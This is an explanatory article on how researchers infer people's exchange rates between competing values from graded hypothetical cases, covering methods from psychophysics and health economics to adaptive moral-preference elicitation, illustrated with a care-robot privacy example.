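# Measuring how people trade off competing values with graded hypothetical cases, and whether the answers are stable enough to guide decisions

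## What does a graded series of cases reveal?

Many decisions trade one value against another, as when a patient must choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A graded series measures how a person makes such a trade-off. A researcher writes hypothetical cases that differ only in one quantity, which rises or falls in steps, and asks the person for a verdict on each case. The verdict usually changes from one option to the other at some level, called the person's switching point. From that point the researcher can infer an exchange rate, which is how much of one value the person gives up for a unit of another. Economists, doctors and moral psychologists ask questions of this kind, as do some researchers who want to build people's values into automated systems.

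Suppose a user who lives alone is setting the rules for a care robot. After a fall, the user may tell the robot to call nobody. How high must the chance p of a serious undetected injury be before the robot should alert the user's family anyway? The series sets p at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The user wants the robot to respect privacy up to 5 per cent and to send an alert from 10 per cent. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) includes a simpler, related case in which a patient refuses medicine and a robot must either accept the refusal or contact the doctor.

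To turn the answers into an exchange rate, let I stand for the badness of the injury if it goes undetected and B for the badness of the privacy breach. Staying silent costs p × I on average. Sending the alert costs B, whatever the user's condition turns out to be. At the level of p where the user is indifferent, the two costs are equal:

p × I = B, and therefore I / B = 1 / p.

The user preferred silence at 5 per cent, so 0.05 × I is at most B, and the injury is at most 20 times as bad as the breach. The user preferred an alert at 10 per cent, so the injury is at least 10 times as bad. The exchange rate lies between 10 and 20. The same arithmetic gives a range for every place at which a user might switch:

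| Highest p at which the user wants silence | Lowest p at which the user wants an alert | Badness of the injury, in privacy breaches |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 100 or more |
| 1% | 2% | 50 to 100 |
| 2% | 5% | 20 to 50 |
| 5% | 10% | 10 to 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 5 to 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 2 to 5 |
| 50% | none | 2 or less |

The width of each range depends on the steps the researcher chose. One more case, at 7 per cent, would narrow this user's range to roughly 10 to 14 or 14 to 20, depending on the answer.

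Doctors reason in nearly the same way about biopsies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor considering a man's risk of high-grade prostate cancer. They raise the risk from 2 per cent and lower it from 98 per cent until the doctor is unsure whether to do a biopsy. A doctor who settles on 10 per cent is treating a missed cancer as 9 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The robot formula would give 10. A biopsy is unnecessary only if the man has no such cancer, which has a chance of 1 − p, so the ratio is (1 − p) / p. The robot breaches the user's privacy whether or not there is an injury, so the ratio is 1 / p. The two ratios always differ by 1, which hardly matters at 5 per cent (19 against 20), but at 50 per cent one is twice the other. Anyone who reads an exchange rate off a switching point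 therefore has to say which harms count and in which outcomes.

### What the inference takes for granted

The calculation assumes that only expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, matters to the user. People's judgments fit that assumption in some experiments but not in others. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues report in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that people judged a plan to save five lives in much the same way whether it would certainly kill one person or had a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred. The expected number of deaths is one in both versions. But when a plan to save two people raised the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points, participants were confident that it should go ahead if the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent and that it should not if the risk rose from 75 to 100 per cent, although the added expected harm was the same.

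Participants also disliked causing a certain loss for a merely probable rescue. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for sure, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1 per cent chance of saving five hundred. The robot's user also weighs a certain loss against an uncertain benefit, since the breach is certain and the injury is not. A user who shares the dislike will want an alert only at a higher p, and the formula will then make the injury look less bad than the user thinks it is. People also may not accept the probabilities they read. Nelkin and colleagues cite evidence that when a story presents an outcome as certain, participants often substitute their own, lower estimate. If the user reads "5 per cent" but believes the chance is 2 per cent, dividing by 5 per cent gives the wrong answer.

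The calculation also assumes that the alert works, which is easy to miss because it isn't stated in the question. If the family's arrival would prevent only half the badness of the injury, indifference means p × I / 2 = B, and the same answers put the exchange rate between 20 and 40. Vickers and colleagues make a similar point about a drug with a 1 per cent risk of a side-effect as serious as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking when that risk is at least 10 per cent. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5 per cent without any change in the patient's values.

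Only p may change along the series, both in the written cases and in what the user imagines. This is hard to ensure. A user who considers the 50 per cent case may picture lying unconscious on the floor, and an unconscious person is no longer refusing anything. Consent alone can shift an exchange rate considerably. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how many civilians a country should sacrifice by bombing to end a war sooner and save soldiers. Everyone judged 21 versions that differed only in their numbers, then judged them again after a change in who was taking part willingly. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the estimated weight of civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell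 to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

Finally, the formula needs a single switching point. Suppose that a user wants an alert at 5 per cent, silence at 10 and an alert again at 20. The first answer implies that the injury is at least 20 times as bad as the breach, and the second that it is at most 10 times as bad, so no exchange rate fits both. A person with consistent values can also have more than one switching point if there are more than two options. The user might want silence at low risk, a call to a nurse who keeps confidences at moderate risk, and a call to the family only at high risk. Many people choose a compromise when one is available, as 71 per cent of participants in the war study did at least once. A series that offers only silence or an alert cannot show this preference.

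### Why one case is not enough

Surveys often present a single dilemma. The robotics site Robohub, for example, asked its readers about Annie, an elderly woman who refuses her medication. Her case sets a robot's duty of care against her privacy and autonomy. The answer shows which way a person leans in that case, but it bounds the relative weight of the competing values on one side only. If the care-robot user had seen only the 10 per cent case and chosen an alert, they might consider the injury 11 times as bad as the breach, or 10,000 times. The refusal at 5 per cent sets the upper bound.

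In moral psychology, relying on a single case has led to a more serious misreading. Participants in the standard experiment judge whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Researchers have tended to take "yes" as a sign that the person judges by consequences alone, and "no" as a sign that the person thinks killing is wrong whatever the benefit. Nelkin and colleagues point out that someone could accept killing one to save five but reject killing one to save two. That person fits neither description but does fit threshold deontology, the view that harming someone is wrong unless the good at stake passes some level. An experiment that includes only the five-life case cannot locate this person's threshold, which would lie somewhere between two lives and five.

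### One person's switch and a group's curve

Researchers rarely publish each participant's answers. They more often report a group curve, which shows the share of people choosing an option at each level of the series. This curve does not necessarily show how a typical person answers. The five invented users of the care robot below each have a perfectly sharp switching point, and Clara answers as the user in the original example did.

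| | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | silence | alert | alert | alert | alert | alert |
| Bert | silence | silence | alert | alert | alert | alert |
| Clara | silence | silence | silence | alert | alert | alert |
| Doug | silence | silence | silence | silence | alert | alert |
| Edith | silence | silence | silence | silence | silence | alert |
| **Share wanting an alert** | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

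The bottom row rises in even steps, although none of the five wavers. A large group of people with no sharp switching point would produce the same curve if each of them had a 20 per cent chance of choosing an alert when p is 2 per cent, a 40 per cent chance when p is 5 per cent, and so on up the series. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher has to look at each person's answers, and preferably ask each person more than once.

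Researchers who study learning met this problem long ago. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, an article on how people and animals learn categories, cites the psychologist Estes's warning that an average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. Some learners discover a rule all at once but at different moments, so their average rises gradually, as if everyone had improved little by little. The war study provides evidence about both the group and individuals. In the six scenarios that allowed no compromise, the share of people willing to sacrifice the civilians rose with the number of soldiers saved per civilian. Some participants switched back and forth between the two extremes as the numbers changed, and Guzmán and colleagues show that a person with a fixed threshold ratio would do the same.

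A manufacturer that saw only the bottom row might set every robot to send an alert from 10 per cent, the lowest level at which a majority wants one. That rule would suit Clara, but Alma and Bert would get their alerts too late, and Doug and Edith would lose privacy they wanted to keep.

### Who asks, and what can go wrong with the answers

All these answers are stated preferences, which people give in reply to hypothetical questions. Economists contrast them with revealed preferences, which they infer from real choices, such as how much more buyers pay for a house near a park. Hypothetical questions are attractive where real choices are rare or would be wrong to stage. In medicine, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued for an international council of regulators and drug companies, describes how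 patients' answers can help to choose what a clinical trial measures and to judge whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The British government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), cites health surveys as the source of the monetary value that officials place on a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by the person's health during it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney, based on their expected years of life, dependent children, past drinking and past crimes. This format, called pairwise comparison, varies several features at once, whereas a graded series varies only one.

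*The Green Book 2026* also warns officials that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and tells them to use stated preferences only when they lack robust data on real choices. Bias and inconsistency need different remedies. Inconsistency is a sign of random error, which is variation with no consistent direction. For example, the user may be tired one day and alert another, and so switch at 5 per cent on Monday and at 20 per cent on Friday. Averaging reduces this error, and averaging four times as many answers halves it if the errors are independent. The analyst must still choose whether to average the percentages or the exchange rates, because the results can differ. The mean of 5 and 20 per cent is 12.5 per cent, which implies an exchange rate of 8, but the mean of the corresponding exchange rates, 20 and 5, is 12.5. Averaging on a logarithmic scale avoids this conflict, and gives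 10 per cent and an exchange rate of 10.

Systematic bias is a shift in one direction caused by how the questions are asked, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose every interview opens with the 50 per cent case, and this first number anchors later answers, pulling them towards it. Users who would otherwise have switched at 8 per cent now switch at 12. A thousand more interviews would only estimate the 12 more precisely. The FDA draft lists anchoring among the biases that a study's design should minimise, along with the effects of question order and of presenting the same change as a loss or a gain.

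Answers are reliable if the same person gives them again under the same conditions, and valid if they measure what they should, which here is how much the user minds an injury compared with an intrusion. Reliable answers can still be invalid. For example, a user who thinks "alert the family" means sending an ambulance may give the same answers every week, but they will be about sending an ambulance rather than alerting the family.

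*The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method*, which concerns surveys of how much people would pay for something, uses a weaker standard of reliability, requiring only that individuals keep their rank order from one occasion to the next. By that standard, Alma, Bert, Clara and Doug could each switch one step later next month and still count as reliable, as long as Edith also switched later and stayed last. This standard is too weak for a robot that has to follow one user's wishes. A stable group curve is no safer a guide, because if Alma and Edith exchanged all their answers, two of the five robots would need new settings but the bottom row of the table would not change.

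## How is the switching point found and turned into a trade-off?

Graded series come from experiments on the senses. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner published the founding book of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. One of the field's classic techniques is the method of limits. The experimenter plays a tone too faint to hear and makes it louder in steps until the listener reports hearing it, then starts with a loud tone and makes it quieter until the listener reports no longer hearing it. The listener's threshold is the average of the levels at which the answer changed. Experimenters go in both directions because listeners get used to giving one answer and change it too late, or expect the change and switch too early.

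The care-robot series uses the same method, but varies the chance of an injury instead of the loudness of a tone. An experimenter can catch a listener who reports a tone when there was only silence, but has no such check on a user who misreports their own values.

### Lists and bisection

The simplest procedure is a list. On an ascending list, the care-robot user sees 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and the researcher stops at the first request for an alert. A descending list starts at 50 per cent and stops at the first request for silence. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, Hungarian patients used a list that ran from ten years down to none to say how many of their next ten years they would give up for full health. Lists are easy to follow but slow when the steps are small. With steps of one percentage point, an ascending list takes 8 questions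 to reach a switching point of 8 per cent and 45 to reach one of 45 per cent.

Bisection is faster. The researcher asks about the middle of the range that is still open, and each answer rules out half of it. Suppose that the user wants silence below 8 per cent and an alert from 8 per cent upwards, and has already asked for silence at 1 per cent and an alert at 50. The search then runs as follows, with the exchange rate again equal to 1 / p:

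| Question | Chance of injury | Answer | Switching point lies between | Badness of the injury, in privacy breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | alert | 1% and 25% | 4 to 100 |
| 2 | 13% | alert | 1% and 13% | 8 to 100 |
| 3 | 7% | silence | 7% and 13% | 8 to 14 |
| 4 | 10% | alert | 7% and 10% | 10 to 14 |
| 5 | 8% | alert | 7% and 8% | 12.5 to 14 |

The first two answers do little to narrow the range of the exchange rate, whose upper limit stays at 100, because a small change in p affects the rate far more near 1 per cent than near 50. A researcher who cares about the exchange rate can instead split the range of p by ratio and start at 7 per cent, which is about seven times 1 per cent and about a seventh of 50. The answer "silence" would then narrow the exchange rate to between 2 and 14 after a single question.

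Bisection is fast, but it can't correct an early mistake. If the user misreads the first question and answers "silence" at 25 per cent, the search never goes below 25 again. Every later answer will be "alert", the range will close on 25 to 26 per cent, and the injury will look 4 times as bad as the breach when the user thinks it is about 13 times as bad. If a researcher instead asked the user about every case on a list, the same mistake would show up as one stray answer among consistent ones. In a bisection the only sign is a long run of identical answers, so it is worth asking the first question again at the end.

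### Raising the risk until the patient switches

Medical researchers call their version the threshold technique. A patient chooses between the present treatment and a new one that offers some benefit and carries some risk. The researcher raises the risk if the patient takes the new treatment and lowers it if the patient refuses. The highest risk the patient still accepts is the maximum acceptable risk. Researchers can also vary a benefit. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies* (van Overbeeke, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned survey of Belgian haemophilia patients in which gene therapy would first leave a patient with six bleeds a year, the same as standard treatment. The number would then move between 1 and 11 depending on the answers, and up to three questions would give an interval for each patient's switching point. The researchers chose the technique partly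 because the disease is rare. They judged that 20 participants could be enough, whereas a survey of pairwise comparisons would need more than 100.

A maximum acceptable risk turns into an exchange rate in the same way as the robot user's switching point. *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* asked people to imagine a treatment that would cut their chance of developing arthritis from 60 to 20 per cent. Suppose that someone would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent of a certain side-effect. If S is the badness of the side-effect and A the badness of arthritis, then at the switching point

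0.10 × S = 0.40 × A, and therefore S = 4 × A.

This holds only if the treatment has no other drawback. The arthritis survey described three risks and varied one while holding the other two at fixed levels, so part of the benefit was already needed to offset those two.

Maximum acceptable risks therefore can't be added together. Someone might accept either a 10 per cent risk of nausea or a 10 per cent risk of infection without the other, but would refuse both together, because the combined harm would be 0.80 × A for a benefit of 0.40 × A. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, warn that decision makers can misread the usual figures for this reason, and calculate which combinations of risks people would accept together.

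*Different diseases, different needs* (Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues, 2024) used the threshold technique to ask Dutch patients about gene therapy for three inherited metabolic diseases. Gaucher disease responds well to existing drugs. Fabry disease varies and tends to be worse in men. Mucopolysaccharidosis type III (MPS III) has no approved treatment and damages the brain from early childhood, so parents answered for the patients. The 85 surveys covered mild side-effects, severe side-effects (those that put the patient in hospital), the need for extra medication, and the chance that the therapy would keep working in the long term. Each task began at a level close to the real risk, as far as published trials could show it.

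| Group | Surveys | Took gene therapy at every risk of mild side-effects | Accepted more than the estimated real risk of severe side-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaucher disease | 15 | 13% | 7% |
| Fabry disease, women | 45 | 39% | 32% |
| Fabry disease, men | 17 | 71% | 75% |
| MPS III, parents | 8 | 75% | 63% |

Willingness to take risks broadly rose with the severity of the disease, although the trend was not statistically significant and the last row includes only eight parents. The estimated real risk of severe side-effects was higher for MPS III than for the other diseases, so those parents were accepting more risk than the percentage in the last column suggests. Doubt about long-term effectiveness put people off most. When gene therapy worked no better than their present treatment, 93 per cent of Gaucher patients, and 86 per cent of women and 73 per cent of men with Fabry disease,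 refused it at every level. When it worked better, 27 per cent of the men would take it with only a 5 per cent chance of lasting success.

Most participants never switched within a task. They accepted gene therapy at every level or refused it at every level, so their answers give only an upper or a lower bound on their exchange rate. When Corazolla and colleagues asked these people to name their own limit, some named a risk of zero and others a risk of 100 per cent. The survey may have attracted people with strong opinions, but larger studies of haemophilia found the same split. The groups were too small for the researchers to calculate an average risk limit, and an average would have described hardly any of these people.

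### Three ways to value a state of health

Health economists place each state of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. They have three main procedures for doing this, and each uses a graded series of cases.

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in a given health state for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability p and immediate death with probability 1 − p. The researcher varies p until the person is indifferent. If full health is valued at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is worth p, so the health state is also worth p. Someone who is indifferent at an 85 per cent chance of success therefore gives the state a value of 0.85. In *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, a computer showed the risk of death by blackening that share of a grid of 100 faces, and varied the odds by a "ping-pong" method,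 which alternates between high and low offers that close in on the point of indifference. As *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains, the value equals p if the person's preferences fit expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability. A person who dreads any gamble with death will insist on a high p, so the method will overstate how good that person thinks the state is.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. If x years in full health are as good as t years in the state, the value of the state is x / t. A person who is indifferent between 7 healthy years and 10 years in the state gives it a value of 0.7. The opening questions usually follow a fixed order. *Time to tweak the TTO* describes the classic version, which offers 10 healthy years first, then none, then 5, and then changes the number in smaller steps. A person who prefers the second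 offer, no years at all, to 10 years in the state considers the state worse than being dead.

States worse than death need a different question, because nobody can be offered fewer than zero years. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. The person compares this twenty-year life with x years in full health followed by death. If the state has value u, the person is indifferent when x = 10 + 10u, so u = (x − 10) / 10. Someone who is indifferent at 6 healthy years gives the state a value of −0.4. The formula assumes that ten bad years count the same whether or not ten good ones come first. Time trade-offs generally also assume that a person who would give up 3 years out of 10 would give up 6 out of 20.

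Janssen and colleagues tried the procedure on 121 people in Rotterdam, who each valued ten states. Average values ranged from 0.946 for the mildest state to −0.104 for the worst, and the median search took seven steps. Of the participants, 95 per cent found the task easy to understand, but 60 per cent found it hard to decide exactly where the two lives became equal.

In a person trade-off, respondents compare programmes that help other people. Suppose one programme saves 100 people and returns them to full health, and another saves m people who will be blind. If the two seem equally good when m is 500, the value of life with blindness is 100 / 500 = 0.2. Few people can name m directly, so *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* began with one programme giving 100 people an extra year of life and another giving 100 people ten extra years, then used bisection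 to find the number at which the programmes were equally good.

In *Burden of disease resulting from chronic mountain sickness*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2012) asked a panel of nine experts how many people with a given symptom doctors would have to cure for a year to do as much good as keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for that year. After up to three rounds of discussion, the panel gave severe headache a weight of 0.231, on a scale from 0 for health to 1 for death. If the weight is 1,000 divided by the number of people cured, the panel's answer was about 4,300 people.

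The three procedures can give one person three different values for the same state. A standard gamble also reflects the person's attitude to risk, and a time trade-off reflects how much they care about distant years. A person trade-off reflects their views on fairness, which can make the gap extreme. For example, someone might reasonably give up three of ten years of life to keep their sight, yet insist that rescuers treat blind and sighted people alike. Their value for blindness would be 0.7 in the time trade-off and 1 in the person trade-off.

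### Bounds on the ratio of two weights

Treatments usually differ in more than two ways. Postmus, Pignatti and colleagues (2022), in *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds*, describe a method for such cases and illustrate it with three features of cancer treatment. The chance of going a year without the disease progressing ranges from 50 to 90 per cent, the risk of severe side-effects from 80 down to 20 per cent, and the risk of moderate but lasting side-effects from 85 down to 45 per cent.

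The patient first imagines a treatment with all three features at their worst levels and picks the one they would most want to move to its best level, then picks the next. This ranks the worst-to-best changes, or swings, by their importance to the patient. In full swing weighting, the patient also puts a number on each swing, which gives exact weights but takes more thought. Postmus and colleagues use bisection instead.

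Suppose a patient ranks the survival swing first and the swing in severe side-effects second. Treatment R offers a 50 per cent chance of survival without progression and a 20 per cent risk of severe side-effects. For treatment T, the figures are 70 per cent and 80 per cent. Choosing T would gain 20 of the 40 points in the survival swing but lose the whole side-effects swing. The patient chooses R, so half the weight of survival is at most the weight of severe side-effects, and the ratio of the survival weight to the side-effects weight is at most 2. In the next question, T offers 80 per cent survival with the same risk, which gains three-quarters of the survival swing. The patient now chooses T, so the ratio is at least 4/3. The two answers therefore place the ratio between 4/3 and 2. If the patient would be indifferent at a survival figure of x per cent, the ratio is 40 / (x − 50).

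These weights apply to whole swings, and the swings differ in length. An exchange rate in percentage points is easier to get from the choices themselves. The patient refused 60 extra points of severe risk in return for 20 points of survival but accepted the same increase for 30 points. One point of survival is therefore worth between 2 and 3 points of severe risk. If the researcher had let survival range up to 95 per cent, the weights would have changed but this exchange rate would not.

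In a test on simulated patients, Postmus and colleagues found that treating the middle of each patient's range as the patient's answer biased the estimated average weights. This shortcut also needed three bisection questions per trade-off to reach the precision that a method using the whole ranges reached with one.

### Allowing for noise

Every procedure so far treats an answer as final. If the user of the care robot sometimes wavers, a range such as 7 to 8 per cent is too confident, and statisticians describe the answers with a curve instead. The logistic curve is the usual choice. In a form that suits exchange rates, the probability of asking for an alert when the chance of injury is p is

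P(alert) = 1 / (1 + (m / p)^k).

The number m sets the curve's location and serves as the switching point, because when p equals m the fraction is 1 and the user asks for an alert half the time. The number k sets the slope, and a steep slope means little noise. For example, two users might both have m = 8 per cent. The first has k = 2 and asks for an alert 20 per cent of the time when the chance of injury is 4 per cent, and 80 per cent of the time when it is 16 per cent. The second has k = 6 and asks for an alert 1.5 per cent and 98.5 per cent of the time at those same chances. Both users have an exchange rate of 12.5, but a single answer from the second is much better evidence of it.

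A computer fits the curve by finding the values of m and k that make the recorded answers most probable. This fails when the only data are a single series of answers with one clean switch. If a user asks for silence at 1, 2 and 5 per cent and for an alert at 10, 20 and 50, the fit keeps improving as k grows, and in the limit any m between 5 and 10 per cent fits equally well. The researcher therefore can't estimate noise from one such series, and has to repeat cases or assume a value of k from other people's answers. A slope fitted to a whole group's pooled answers can't stand in for one person's k, because it also reflects disagreement between people.

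The logistic curve also implies that errors are very rare far from the switching point. But people sometimes press the wrong button even at levels far from it, such as 50 per cent, and one such slip can flatten the fitted curve. Some models therefore add a small constant probability of a careless answer.

### Trading several features at once

The same curve links pairwise comparisons to exchange rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, each case has a score v, and the probability that a person prefers case A to case B depends only on the difference between their scores:

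P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(vA − vB)).

In its original form the model gives every case a separate score. To learn what the scores depend on, researchers write each one as a weighted sum of the case's features. Suppose that a participant in a kidney-allocation study like the one in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* has these weights:

v = 0.10 × years of life gained + 0.30 × number of dependent children.

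A childless patient who would gain 12 years and a patient with one child who would gain 9 both score 1.2, so the participant chooses each half the time. One child is therefore worth three years, which is the ratio of the weights, 0.30 / 0.10. If the childless patient would instead gain 20 years, that patient's score rises to 2.0 and the participant chooses them 69 per cent of the time.

Halving both weights leaves the exchange rate at three years per child, but the participant then chooses the patient with 20 years only 60 per cent of the time. The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, and their overall size shows how consistently the person applies it, much as k does in the logistic curve. Comparing two people's raw weights can therefore mislead, since the person with larger weights may simply answer more consistently.

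Comparisons show only differences between scores, so they don't show where 0 and 1 lie on a health scale. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, analysed paired comparisons from 3,994 people with probit regression, a close relative of the logistic model, and then needed a second regression to place the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Features without a natural unit are harder to interpret. *From Weights to Words* (2026) had 450 people judge everyday moral dilemmas and described the options on ten dimensions found by a language model, including moral integrity and social harmony. A model can estimate a weight for each dimension, but "two units of harmony per unit of integrity" means little until someone defines the units.

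People seem comfortable with comparisons. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025), 123 people tried five methods of assessing preferences. PAPRIKA, which has people compare pairs of treatments that differ in two features, scored 4.0 out of 5 for letting them express which treatment they preferred, against 3.6 for the standard gamble and 3.5 for the time trade-off. These scores reflect how the methods felt to a highly educated sample and don't show which method measured their values best.

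### Choosing the next question

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of options. Fifteen options make 105 pairs, as *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) points out, and few people will answer them all. Adaptive questioning, or active learning, uses the answers so far to choose the next case. A question adds almost no information if the model already predicts the answer with 99 per cent probability. The most useful case tends to be one where the model gives both answers equal probability, which in a graded series means a case near the estimated switching point. Bisection applies the same idea but assumes that people never make mistakes. With a model that allows for noise, later questions can return to a range that earlier answers had nearly ruled out.

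Which questions are useful depends on the aim. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* looks for the single best option, so its method re-ranks the options after every answer and searches down from the top for a pair it has not yet asked about. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) instead keeps the set of all value functions that fit the person's answers and picks questions that split this set. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) takes comparisons from clinicians, who have little time, and draws the cases from real patients' outcomes. Without such a limit, an algorithm could choose a comparison that is informative in theory but that no clinician would ever face.

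Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined how well adaptive questioning works for moral judgments, which may violate its assumptions. They tested it on simulated people whose true weights they knew. Most of these people scored cases by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. One adaptive method always chose the pair whose answer was least certain under its current model. The other, a Bayesian method, kept track of many possible models and chose the pair whose answer would best distinguish between them. A third procedure picked pairs at random. Keswani and colleagues then checked how many of 1,000 new comparisons each procedure predicted correctly.

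The first assumption is that preferences don't change. In the simulations, they changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some simulated people began to care about only one feature, some went from caring about one to caring about all, and some adopted entirely new weights. Both adaptive methods beat random questions until the change. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered well, and in one scenario it overtook random questions within ten comparisons of an early change. With ten features and a later change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. They had aimed their questions at the old switching points and kept using the old answers to choose new questions, whereas random questions don't depend on earlier answers.

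Adaptive methods also need the right form of model. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that the moral weight of one feature can depend on the others. A participant might give more weight to a patient's children if the patient is young. A single exchange rate between children and years then doesn't exist, and a weighted sum can at best approximate the person's judgments. Adaptive questions still helped when the simulated people used a few such interactions among many features, but the advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew, or when the people relied on features missing from the model. For simulated people who followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50, adaptive questions were at best slightly better than random ones, and with few features they were sometimes worse.

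The source of the noise mattered more than the amount. When the simulated people had fixed weights but made errors comparing the scores, so that close calls went wrong most often, the Bayesian method stayed ahead of random questions even when the errors were large. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, both adaptive methods lost nearly all of their advantage, because there was no longer a fixed switching point for the questions to close in on.

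Some of these failures have remedies. A researcher who expects early answers to be unsettled can discard them or give them less weight, and one who suspects interactions can include them in the model. But most remedies require knowing beforehand which assumption will fail. The simulated people were also simpler than real ones, and each simulation broke only one assumption. Keswani and colleagues call for experiments in which real participants answer both adaptive and random comparisons.

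## Do moral judgments follow the numbers, and what of people who refuse to trade?

A switching point exists only if a person's verdict changes as the numbers change. Choices between lives are a hard test of this. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever it achieves will give the same answer in every case in a series. So will someone who always wants the most survivors, as long as every case saves more people than it kills.

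### More lives saved, more support

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, showed each participant a single case and compared answers across groups. In Study 1, 110 people read about Harry, whose plan to save others from a terrorist attack could work only if one or more bystanders died. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead from −5 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating above zero as support. Support was 27 per cent for killing 99 people to save 100, 48 per cent for killing one to save two, and 80 per cent for killing one to save 100. It was also just over 80 per cent when saving two people carried only a 2 per cent chance of killing the bystander, which is again 100 lives saved per expected death. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the confidence interval around the 48 per cent figure is wide, from 31 to 66 per cent.

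Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one extra person alive, yet support for them differed. This suggests that people respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives taken rather than the difference between them. Study 2 fixed the ratio at two and varied the difference. Support was 49 per cent for killing one to save two, 48 per cent for killing 10 to save 20, and 59 per cent for killing 100 to save 200, and the differences were not significant. A rule based on ratios makes some sense, since killing 100 to save 200 amounts to making the one-for-two trade a hundred times. But with 135 participants the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so the size of the net gain may still matter a little.

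A second version of Study 2 used a more detailed story. A missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in the field below. Killing one person to save two had 80 per cent support, compared with 49 per cent in Harry's story. Support in Harry's story reached 80 per cent only at a ratio of 100 people saved for each person killed.

Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people make more extreme judgments when a story is concrete. But the stories also differ in whether the death is needed. Harry's plan requires the bystander to die, whereas Bob's rocket would work just as well if the field were empty. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Because the stories differ in both ways, the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed,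 but it does show that a ratio such as "two lives per life" doesn't fully describe a case.

Study 3 kept the missile story but varied the chance that the explosion would kill anyone from 1 to 100 per cent, adjusting the number of people in the field to keep expected deaths the same. Among 616 participants, support was 72 per cent at a ratio of 1.25, 74 per cent at 2 and 88 per cent at 5. The chance of killing made no detectable difference. In Study 4, the deaths in the field were certain, but the missile might miss the house. The table shows the share of 603 participants who wanted Bob to fire.

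| Chance that the missile hits the house | Kill 4 to save an expected 5 | Kill 1 to save an expected 2 | Kill 1 to save an expected 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 50% | 44% |
| 10% | 51% | 62% | 67% |
| 20% | 66% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 72% | 87% | 93% |

The expected number of lives saved is the same in every row of a column, so a person who cared only about expected lives would give the same answer in each row. But support rose steeply as the chance of saving people increased. Killing four to save five for sure had about as much support as killing one for a 20 per cent chance of saving 25, although the second plan saves four times as many people on average for each person killed. Each cell has only about 40 people, which probably explains oddities such as the 45 per cent in the first column.

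Different groups gave similar answers when they judged the same case. Support for Harry's one-for-two plan was 48 and 49 per cent in two studies, and support for Bob's was 80, 80 and 87 per cent in three. This is good evidence that the group curve is reproducible, at least among American internet users who read the same wording.

### A threshold or a weight

When each person judges only one case, the results give a curve for the group but don't show where any individual switches. They still allow a rough estimate of how many people have a switching point. In Study 1, 27 per cent of those asked about killing 99 to save 100 supported it, and they might support every plan that saves more than it kills. Of those asked about killing one to save 100, 20 per cent did not support it, and they might refuse every plan. If the groups were alike, and if nobody becomes less willing as the ratio of people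 saved to people killed rises, the remaining 53 per cent or so would switch somewhere in between.

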